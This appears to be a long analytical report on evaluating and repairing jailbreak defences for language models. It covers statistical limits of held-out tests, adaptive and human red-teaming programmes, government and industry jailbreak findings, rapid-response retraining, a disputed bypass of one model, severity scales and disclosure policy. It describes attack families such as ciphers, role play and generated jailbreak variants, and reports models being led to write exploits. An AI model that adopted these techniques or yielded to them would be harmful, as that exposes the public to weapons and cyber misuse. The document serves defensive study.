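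Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, report that AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families left out of training, with no false positives. Their evaluation used four families:

- one that paraphrases its queries
- one that optimises them
- one that trains a model to write them
- one that makes random changes to existing queries

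The four attack families write queries in different ways, but all of them can produce many variations on the same request, which is the pattern AdvGuard is designed to detect. When one family is left out of training, the detector still learns that pattern from the other three. A harder test would leave out every attack that sends a series of similar queries, then test the detector on attacks that succeed with one query or keep changing the subject. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of attack are possible.

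The result is also suspiciously good. In the paper's main tests, AdvGuard's recall ranged from 91% to 100%, depending on the attack and the harmless queries mixed with it. A detector shouldn't normally do better on attacks it wasn't trained on, so the held-out test was probably easier in some other way.

### What a small test can establish

Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If a detector misses a share p of attacks, its chance of catching n independent attacks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

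p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 attacks, the upper bound on the miss rate is 4.9%, so Reflex-Guard could have a true miss rate of almost one in 20 despite its perfect score on 60 suffix prompts. With no misses in n attacks, the bound is approximately 3/n, which gives 5% here.

The same formula works for attack types. Suppose a developer decides in advance that a type defeats the detector if more than 10% of its attacks get through. If none of four types defeats it, the share of all types that would could still be as high as 53%. More types reduce the bound slowly:

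| Number tested with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---:|---:|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Testing 10,000 prompts from each of the four types would measure the miss rate for those types very precisely but leave the 53% bound unchanged. The bound also assumes that the developer drew the types at random from all those an attacker might use, but developers use types that are already public and that they can reproduce. No formula can correct for this, so the bound is best read as showing that four successes are weak evidence about other attack types.

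The prompts within a type may not be independent either. If 60 prompts come from six templates and all ten prompts from a template succeed or fail together, the test contains only six independent observations. The upper bound on the miss rate then rises from 4.9% to 39%. Developers should report the number of templates along with the number of prompts.

The attack type with the worst result may be worst partly by chance. If ten attack types all have a true miss rate of 10% and each is tested on 20 prompts, there is about a 76% chance that at least one will show a miss rate of 20% or more. Testing the worst type again on fresh prompts will show whether it is really harder than the others.

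### Mistakes that distort the results

Information about the left-out attack type can leak into training even after the developer removes its examples. If the same harmful request appears as role play in training and as a cipher in the test, the detector might recognise the request without having learned anything about ciphers. It is therefore better to use different requests in the two sets. Templates are harder to separate because people copy popular jailbreaks between datasets and change the request inside. A search for identical prompts will not find these copies.

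Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in another dataset. Leaving out one dataset could therefore still leave some of its prompts in training, which would tend to make false positives look rarer than they are. Overlap probably had a larger effect in a test by Majhi and colleagues. Gemma 2 had an F1 of 79.5% on five sources when trained on four others, and 99.7% on the same test when trained on a random mixture of all nine. That mixture probably contained many of the test prompts, so the higher figure isn't evidence of how well the model handles new attacks.

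Some attacks in a test may not work. For example, the guarded model might understand only 40 of 100 encoded prompts. If the detector catches all 60 prompts that don't work and 20 of the 40 that do, its miss rate appears to be 20%, but it misses half of the working attacks. A developer can avoid this problem by running the prompts with the detector off and keeping only those that get a harmful answer. Sharma and colleagues did something similar with a model that had no safeguards, whereas Ahmed and colleagues do not report checking whether their attacks worked on any model.

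Testing a whole system also requires judging whether each answer is harmful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed, but an automated judge detects only ten of them and wrongly counts ten failures as successes. The reported success rate of 2% is correct, but half the reported successes are false. If a better defence then stopped every attack, the judge might still report a success rate of about 1%. Judges can be particularly unreliable on a new attack type because, like the defence, they may be unable to decode the answer. People should check a sample of the verdicts for every attack type, including answers the judge labelled harmless.

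A guard's output can also be hard to score. In Young's study, Granite Guardian correctly flagged 50% of harmful prompts and explicitly allowed 12.5%. It apparently gave no usable verdict on the remaining 37.5%, and sometimes answered the prompt as an ordinary assistant would. Whether those responses count as misses depends on how the surrounding software handles output with no readable verdict.

Finally, a test needs harmless prompts that resemble the attacks. Fomin tried several versions of the instructions given to Llama 3.1 8B for detecting instructions hidden in other material. Telling it to act as a security analyst raised the share of attacks it caught from 11% to 93%, but it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails from one of the attack datasets, so it had little ability to tell an email with a hidden instruction from one without. Across all harmless prompts it flagged 19%, which might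 seem tolerable for a first stage that only sends prompts on for another check.

For an encoding test, a matched harmless set could contain recipes and ordinary messages in the same encoding as the attacks. For a role-play test, it could contain stories with similar characters but no harmful request. The set also has to be large enough to verify the false positive rate the developer wants. To show with 95% confidence that a detector flags fewer than 0.1% of such prompts, the developer needs to test about 3,000 of them with no false positives.

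## Testing against attackers who adapt to the defence

A held-out family test uses attacks chosen in advance. A real attacker sees how the defence responds to one attempt before choosing the next, so a defence that does well on a fixed set of attacks, even unseen types, may still fail against a persistent attacker.

Repetition alone helps an attacker considerably. If a defence blocks 99% of attacks, 200 independent attempts have an 87% chance of getting at least one through. Feedback helps even more. Suppose an attack involves eight choices with four options each, and only one of the 65,536 combinations works. An attacker who learns nothing from failure would need about 33,000 attempts on average. If the attacker could tell whether each change brought the attack closer to working, they could settle the choices one at a time, in at most 25 attempts. Commercial systems reveal much less than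 this, but an attacker can still learn from a refusal or from an answer that stops halfway.

Fixed tests also become less useful as developers improve their models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test on known prompt injections hidden in data from connected apps. GPT-5.1 scored 65% on it, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 100%, so it can no longer measure differences between strong models. OpenAI has since added tests with GPT-Red, a model it trained to keep finding new attack strategies.

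### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers had already learned from image classifiers that a defence should be tested against attackers who adapt to it. An attacker can fool a classifier by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published methods for detecting such images and defeated all ten with attacks designed for them.

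Researchers who proposed defences then began to include adaptive attacks in their own tests, but many of these attacks were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 defences, many of which had passed their designers' adaptive tests. They concluded that researchers must tailor adaptive attacks carefully to each defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks defeated most of 12 recent language model defences, although most of the 12 had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

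A useful test assumes that attackers know how the defence works and can keep trying until they run out of time or money. Testers should report how much effort the attackers needed, because a success rate means little without the attackers' budget. OpenAI now reports one of its jailbreak tests this way, giving the model's worst-case result at several attacker budgets. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on this test. OpenAI ran it on the model without its classifiers and describes the results as directional.

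### How to run a human test

A human red-teaming programme starts with a list of target questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need to answer. The choice matters because some questions are much harder to get the model to answer than others. In their programme, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest.

The organisers also need a way to decide whether an answer is harmful enough to count as a successful attack. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each question, then used its answers to write a rubric listing the important points. If that model's answers contain ten of these points on average and the pass mark is half, an answer with five or more counts as a success.

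People can exploit a rubric without getting much useful information. Some red-teamers asked for very long answers, which were likely to include some of the rubric's points. Others reworded a harmful question until it was almost innocent. Sharma and colleagues believe many high-scoring answers scored much higher than their usefulness justified. This may be right, but it is a developer's judgement about its own system and would be more convincing if outside experts had read the answers.

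Payment affects which attacks people look for. Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered. An answer earned full credit once it was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to improve it beyond that. Cunningham and colleagues later raised the maximum to $35,000 and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on many questions. They also added a 5% bonus for each answer with at least three-quarters of the unguarded model's detail.

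Participants should have at least as much access as the attackers the developer is worried about. Sharma and colleagues told participants how the system was designed and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed. A novice trying to make a weapon would not get that feedback. Cunningham and colleagues later gave participants old questions and their rubrics to practise with, which improved the quality of submissions.

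Finally, the organisers have to record how much effort people put in. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into blocks of time and counted each block in which a participant used the system. With five-minute blocks, for example, activity in 12 blocks counts as one hour. This misses time spent planning away from the system, so they also paid participants a flat $50 to report their hours. The resulting estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The commonly quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of that interval. The researchers warn that people may have overstated their hours.

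Query counts also need filtering. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for something other than attacks.

### Anthropic's prototype and public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues received 800 applications and invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part. The participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak. The attacks in nine reports got answers to more than six of the ten questions, at half the detail of an unguarded model. When the researchers required full detail, no single report had attacks that got answers to more than five questions. The most successful participant got answers to six after combining several reports.

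The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No developer could offer such a system to the public, so the result is weak evidence about the more permissive systems people use.

One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to the software error described earlier, which let some text through after it had been flagged. They did not count this as a failure of the classifier, but an attacker would still have received the text. A test that ran the classifier on saved conversations would have missed the error. Red-teamers therefore need to attack the complete system, including the code that carries out the classifier's decisions.

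In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of its defence that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past the defence on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

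The successful strategies were effective versions of familiar attacks, including ciphers, role play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words. Anthropic had announced the demonstration in the same post that reported a refusal rate of over 95% on automated attacks, and people found a universal jailbreak within a week.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader assessed each answer immediately, whereas a real attacker would have to follow an answer's instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On its ordinary service, it could have updated the classifiers after finding a weakness and investigated users who repeatedly triggered them.

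The grader made mistakes as well. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% for one question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Most of the affected users had resubmitted their answers.

### What the published counts can establish

Cunningham and colleagues later used similar programmes to compare four systems. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, the attacks that answered more than five of eight questions. The intervals below are exact 95% confidence intervals, calculated on the assumption that vulnerabilities turn up independently:

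| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Newest system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

An exact conditional test can show how easily chance could produce the roughly twofold difference between the first two systems. Together, the two systems had 15 vulnerabilities in 921,000 queries, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of those queries. If both systems were equally weak, each vulnerability would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier, which would therefore have had 3.7 of the 15 on average. The probability that it would have two or fewer is:

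P = Σ C(15, k) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to 2 ≈ 0.25

If the two designs had the same true rate, a difference at least this large in the exchange classifier's favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the ratio is also very wide, so the older design's true rate could be anywhere from half to 19 times the exchange classifier's.

The newest system's vulnerability rate was 3.7 times lower than the older design's, but that rate is based on one vulnerability, and the same test gives a probability of 0.15. The three newer systems, which all judge answers in context, had a combined eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Comparing that combined rate with the older design's gives a probability of about 0.045. This is somewhat better evidence that the newer systems are stronger, although combining them after seeing the results makes it look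 better than it is. Cunningham and colleagues had also changed the rewards and replaced half the questions before testing the last two systems.

Even these probabilities are too optimistic, because they treat queries as independent. One person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, and someone who finds one vulnerability can often find others like it. If the 13 vulnerabilities in the older design came from five ideas, the effective sample would be closer to five than to 13.

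The rate also depends on how participants work. If one participant ran a script that sent the exchange classifier 200,000 prompts with no chance of success, its measured rate would fall by almost half without any improvement in security.

Settling the comparison by counting vulnerabilities would take far more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a real twofold difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive, the two programmes together would need to find about 55 independent vulnerabilities. At these rates, that would take roughly 2 million queries to each system. The better argument for the exchange classifier is that it closes a known gap in the older design. The counts are consistent with that argument but add little to it.

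### What discovery time adds

Developers want to know how much work a defence creates for an attacker. The time people need to find an attack measures this more closely than the number of queries they send. Time is also harder to inflate, because a script can send thousands of prompts while a person thinks of one.

Cunningham and colleagues reported four attacks on the older design that got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and these took 27 hours each to find on average. They reported only one such attack on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours to find. That suggests a considerable improvement, but the 100-hour figure is one person's own estimate.

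The two-stage cascade had almost the same vulnerability rate as the exchange classifier, but a shorter average discovery time for high-risk vulnerabilities, at only 33 hours. The cascade may have been easier to break, or the participants may have been better prepared because they had old questions and rubrics to practise on.

Average discovery times also leave out everyone who failed. The newest system's only high-risk vulnerability took its finder 30 hours, so the average for high-risk vulnerabilities is 30 hours, even though participants in the whole programme spent an estimated 1,736. The average is a better guide to how long a talented or lucky attacker needs, while the total is a better guide to how long a group of typical participants needs. A developer should report both, along with the time spent by people who found nothing.

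### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests developers' safeguards independently. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although the effort required had risen sharply in some areas. For two models released six months apart, jailbreaks for biological misuse took its experts 40 times as long on the more resistant one. Davies, a member of the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models.

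This protection can be uneven within a single model. On one model, AISI's testers needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the gap to developers' decision to concentrate their defences on a few severe harms. A toxic answer obtained within hours of a model's release is therefore very little evidence about its biological safeguards.

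More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In AISI's data, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that differences in resistance usually depend on how much effort and money a company has put into its defences.

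Cybersecurity safeguards have held up less well than the best biological ones. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks where the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

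The institute then tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched with stronger safeguards. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security company Penligent, summarises the results OpenAI published. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and developed some of them within hours. The testers had grey-box access, meaning they knew more about the safeguards than an ordinary customer but did not have full access to the system. OpenAI says it reproduced and took measures against the attacks AISI reported. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the version of Sol released in August 2026 has the same safeguards as the July version.

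The breadth of these attacks is more worrying than their speed. They worked on long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, and they apparently did not lower the model's scores on public tests of offensive hacking. A developer therefore cannot count on a successful jailbreak to make the model less useful. By contrast, the two disguises that Cunningham and colleagues measured made Claude Opus 4 much worse at science questions.

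OpenAI had also used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 A100 chips running for a year. These searches may well have found attacks that OpenAI fixed, but AISI's success suggests that they do not replace skilled people. Automation helps attackers too. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such methods spread, the number of hours a human expert needs to find a jailbreak will become a less reliable measure of security.

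### What "no universal jailbreak found" supports

A developer's report that nobody found a universal jailbreak applies only to the people who tried, the time they spent and the definition used. Anthropic reports that participants in a paid programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on its newest system without finding an attack that got it to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unguarded model would give.

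If universal jailbreaks turned up at a steady rate, finding none in 1,736 hours would be good evidence that the rate was below one per 580 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. The bound applies only to people with the same mix of skills, tools and access as the participants, and most participants were probably less effective than the best attackers.

Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade that the programme's participants had missed. A developer who relied on the bounty alone would have had good evidence about moderately skilled attackers but would have underestimated experts.

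An attack that falls short of the universal standard can still be dangerous. Sharma and colleagues used a simple model, meant only as an illustration, to estimate how much partial success would help someone carry out a long scientific process. They assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. The chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. A real attacker could spend longer on the missing steps or look them up elsewhere, so the safeguards probably help less than this figure implies.

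A claim that a defence withstands attack is more useful when it includes the attacker's budget. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to jailbreak. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

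This does not contradict AISI's findings on Sol, because AISI had grey-box access and tested the model before OpenAI had responded to its reports. It also does not show that either model is secure at higher budgets. For example, the safety case by Clymer and colleagues covers a novice with up to $30,000 to spend, so a developer relying on it would need tests with a budget at least twice FAR.AI's figure.

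## Repairing the defence after a new attack is found

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back into service in July 2026, it wrote that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. A developer who accepts this needs a way to repair the defence after an attack gets through, and the repair has to stop variants of the attack as well as the exact prompts that were reported.

### From the report to the release

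A repair goes through eight steps:

1. Receive the report. Ask for the prompts, the answers, the model version and the time, and find out whether the technique is already public.
2. Reproduce the attack on the complete system with every safeguard on. Models choose tokens partly at random, so run it many times and record how often it works.
3. Judge its severity, mainly by comparing what an attacker gains with what other tools already offer. A severe attack may need a temporary block the same day.
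4. Generate variants that change the harmful request, the wording and the details of the method. Keep some of them out of training.
5. Add a rule, retrain the classifier, or do both.
6. Retest on the variants kept back, on old attacks, on ordinary traffic and on harmless text in the same form as the attack.
7. Release the repair to part of the traffic first, and keep the previous version ready in case false positives jump.
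8. Search stored conversations for earlier uses of the attack, and watch for successors.

Developers can easily neglect to retest a repaired defence on old attacks. Retraining changes how the defence scores all kinds of text, so a repair that stops the new attack can also make it miss more of the old ones. If the miss rate on 5,000 old attacks rose from 2% to 4%, for example, another 100 would get through, and a developer who tested only the new attack wouldn't notice.

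### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed treating fast repair as a strategy in itself. They noted that people had publicly broken some of the strongest defences within hours of release, and asked how much a defence could learn from a handful of successful attacks.

Their method relies on a step they call proliferation. A language model reads one successful jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes new jailbreaks in the same style for other harmful requests. The researchers ran this step 1,000 times for each attack type, then used the results, along with harmless prompts from WildChat, to update the defence. They compared five ways of updating it, and fine-tuning the guard classifier worked best.

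The test covered six attack types, including ciphers and attacks spread over several turns. After it was given one example of each type, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new prompts that used the same attacks and by 93.6% on variants, such as a different cipher. Both figures are averages over three guarded models.

These are relative reductions. An attack that had succeeded 50% of the time would now succeed 0.2% of the time, and an equally successful variant would succeed 3.2% of the time. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts with the variant would still have a 48% chance of at least one success.

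Most of the improvement came from the generated examples. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the guard on the observed jailbreaks alone, those attacks and their variants together succeeded about 12% of the time. Adding examples from 1,000 generation attempts per jailbreak type lowered the rate to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the examples helped less.

They also had a language model write text-matching rules. These cut the success rate of the original attacks by a factor of more than 15, but did much worse than the fine-tuned guard on variants of those attacks. A rule can therefore be a sensible temporary defence while a classifier is being retrained, but a poor permanent one.

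Fine-tuning only slightly increased the number of harmless prompts the guard refused. This may be partly because the training and test prompts both came from WildChat, so the increase could be larger for other users.

All the variants belonged to attack types the guard had just learned, so the results show how well a repair covers close variants of a known attack, but not how well it would stop an unseen type. The method also depends on someone being able to recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it, and the researchers warn that the method may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm.

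### Defences that update themselves

A developer can also automate the whole cycle. In August 2026, Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, described a system that writes its own rules while it runs. It handles each request as follows:

1. A language model labels the form of the request, such as a story within a story, and retrieves up to two stored rules for that form.
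2. It decides from those rules whether to answer or refuse, and the guarded model responds.
3. It rates the response for harm from 1 to 10. If the rating is 7 or more, it writes a new rule that describes the form of the attack and leaves out the subject.

The system changes only its stored rules, so it can protect a model that the developer rents through an API. It needs about three times as many model calls as an unprotected model and takes 43% longer to respond.

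Hu and Hooi tested four attacks on three models, starting each time with no rules. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 5% and 58% of the time, according to a language model judge. With the system running, none succeeded more than 3.5% of the time. On Gemini 3 Flash, success fell almost to zero after the first batch of 20 prompts.

The test made fast learning easier by sending one type of attack at a time, with the same kind of disguise around different requests. The stored rules only partly explain the low success rates. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the system let through 0.4% to 3.5% of attacks, depending on the type, while AegisLLM, a rival that stores nothing between requests, let through 1% to 4%. When Hu and Hooi stopped the system from writing new rules, attacks succeeded substantially more often, which is better evidence that the rules help.

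Three of the success rates on Gemini are 0.1%, but the researchers describe a set of 520 harmful requests, so a single success would give a rate of 0.19%. Either they averaged several runs or the figures contain an error. They also report that the system withstood an attack designed to avoid triggering its rules, but give no success rate for that attack.

On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the system's refusal rate rose from 3.6% with no stored rules to 9.6% after it had encountered all four attacks. This contradicts the abstract's claim that false refusals do not increase as the memory grows. Hu and Hooi blame the step that labels requests, which mistook phrases such as "kill a process" for attacks. But a wrong label can cause a false refusal only if there is a stored rule to apply, so the growing set of rules was also responsible.

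In the published procedure, the system still returns an answer to the user after rating it as harmful and writing a rule about it. Withholding the answer would offer some protection against the first attack of a new type, but all users would have to wait for the rating before seeing an answer.

### The Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the finding reached the Trump administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

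On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence. The order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the government later said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official also blamed the way Anthropic had responded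 to the government's concerns. On that account, the order was about trust in the company as well as the jailbreak.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor and argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that recalling models over such narrow findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could also find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

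Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request and said Anthropic was not paying her. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), she said that Fable 5 had refused one request about insecure code and complied with a related one, and that this was the model working as intended for cyber defence.

The comparison with other models is good evidence that the outputs in the report added little danger, but weaker evidence that the technique adds little, because it might have got more out of Fable 5 on harder code. Anthropic's list of uses also puts exploit development in the high-risk group that its classifiers should block. Calling the bypass minor therefore depends on the fact that weaker models could write the same exploit.

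On 26 June, the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

The 99% figure is for an attack that Anthropic had already studied and trained the classifier to stop, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one. The closest comparable result from Peng and colleagues is the 99.6% reduction on the same attacks, and their guard did worse on variants. Anthropic published no result for variants. It reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this assessment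 covered both the old and new safeguards, so it is not evidence that the repair made a difference.

Fable 5 sends the requests it blocks to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right that the bypass was minor, the new classifier probably added little security in this case and made the model slightly worse for programmers.

In a separate dispute, Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic said some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic also said that Pliny had coaxed the model past its own refusals, which does not switch off the separate classifiers, and that a review of recent use found no evidence of anyone bypassing those classifiers to get dangerous material. These replies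 rely largely on Anthropic's own records, which outsiders cannot check.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe the severity of Amazon's finding. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four axes, shown here with a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to look for software flaws:

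| Axis | What it measures | Hypothetical case | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Finds flaws that scanners miss, but an expert has to discard many false leads | Moderate |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks it works on | Works on three types of flaw | Moderate |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Needs skilled prompting and about 30 attempts | Low |
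| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A researcher found it after months of work and told only the developer | Zero |

The four scores add up to a total that corresponds to a level from CJS-0 (no significant risk) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

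Suppose the total in the example corresponds to CJS-1, or low severity. Reviewers can raise the final rating above that level but cannot lower it. They might raise it to CJS-3 if one of the flaws were critical, previously unknown and present in widely used software. They could also raise it if the developer had no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or if attackers could combine it with another jailbreak.

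A jailbreak's rating can also change while the model stays the same. If the researcher posted the technique online, discoverability would go from zero to the maximum, and the total might reach a higher level. Developers should therefore score a jailbreak again when it becomes public or when other tools match the model's capabilities.

The floor stops a developer from lowering an inconvenient result after calculating it, but the developer still chooses the four scores. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon finding is right, the capability gain would be zero and the rating would be CJS-0. That rating would not independently settle the dispute, because Anthropic published the scale after the government had acted.

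In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released its own framework for rating cyber jailbreaks, Kumari reports in *Explained*. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The framework uses four similar axes, each scored from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating, so it has more influence than it would in a simple sum. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

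### Where researchers can report jailbreaks

A repair usually starts with a report, and many developers make reporting difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies require researchers who report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. These agreements can prevent researchers from disclosing a jailbreak publicly even after the developer has fixed it, and may also prevent them from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

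Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

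Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address, with evidence that it produced detailed guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong approach because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, pointing to methods that can block a whole class of attacks from a few examples.

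Two authors have proposed an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them, notify every affected developer and allow publication after a fixed period. Computer security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. Both work with people who find jailbreaks, so they have an interest in better terms for researchers, but developers who rate weaknesses in their own models have at least as strong an interest in keeping the ratings low.

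Known attacks can keep working for a long time if nobody fixes the defence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The developers of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes, but four models are too few to show that better reporting caused the difference.

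### Repair compared with prevention

Repair leaves people exposed until the developer learns of an attack and releases a fix, whereas prevention can protect them from the first day. Suppose attackers use a new method for 20 days before anyone reports it, and the repair takes another five. Cutting the repair time to one day would reduce the exposure from 25 days to 21, while halving the time to the first report would reduce it to 15. Developers may therefore shorten the exposure more by improving monitoring and reporting than by speeding up training.

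Fable 5 was an unusual case because the suspension stopped attackers from using the bypass while Anthropic repaired the defence. But it took the model away from everyone else for nearly three weeks, which would be hard to justify for every narrow jailbreak.

How much a delay in repairing the defence matters depends on the harm. A novice who needs weeks of answers to make a weapon may lose access partway through, but someone who has already got a working exploit for an unknown software flaw can keep using it after the developer repairs the model.

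Developers cannot repair a defence against an attack they don't know about. If ten people independently find the same jailbreak and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is a 35% chance that none of them reports it. The chance is higher if malicious users find methods that honest researchers don't look for. Developers can search past conversations for unreported attacks, and Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days partly for this purpose. However, a detector or a person must still recognise the harmful answer, and an unfamiliar disguise may hide it from both.

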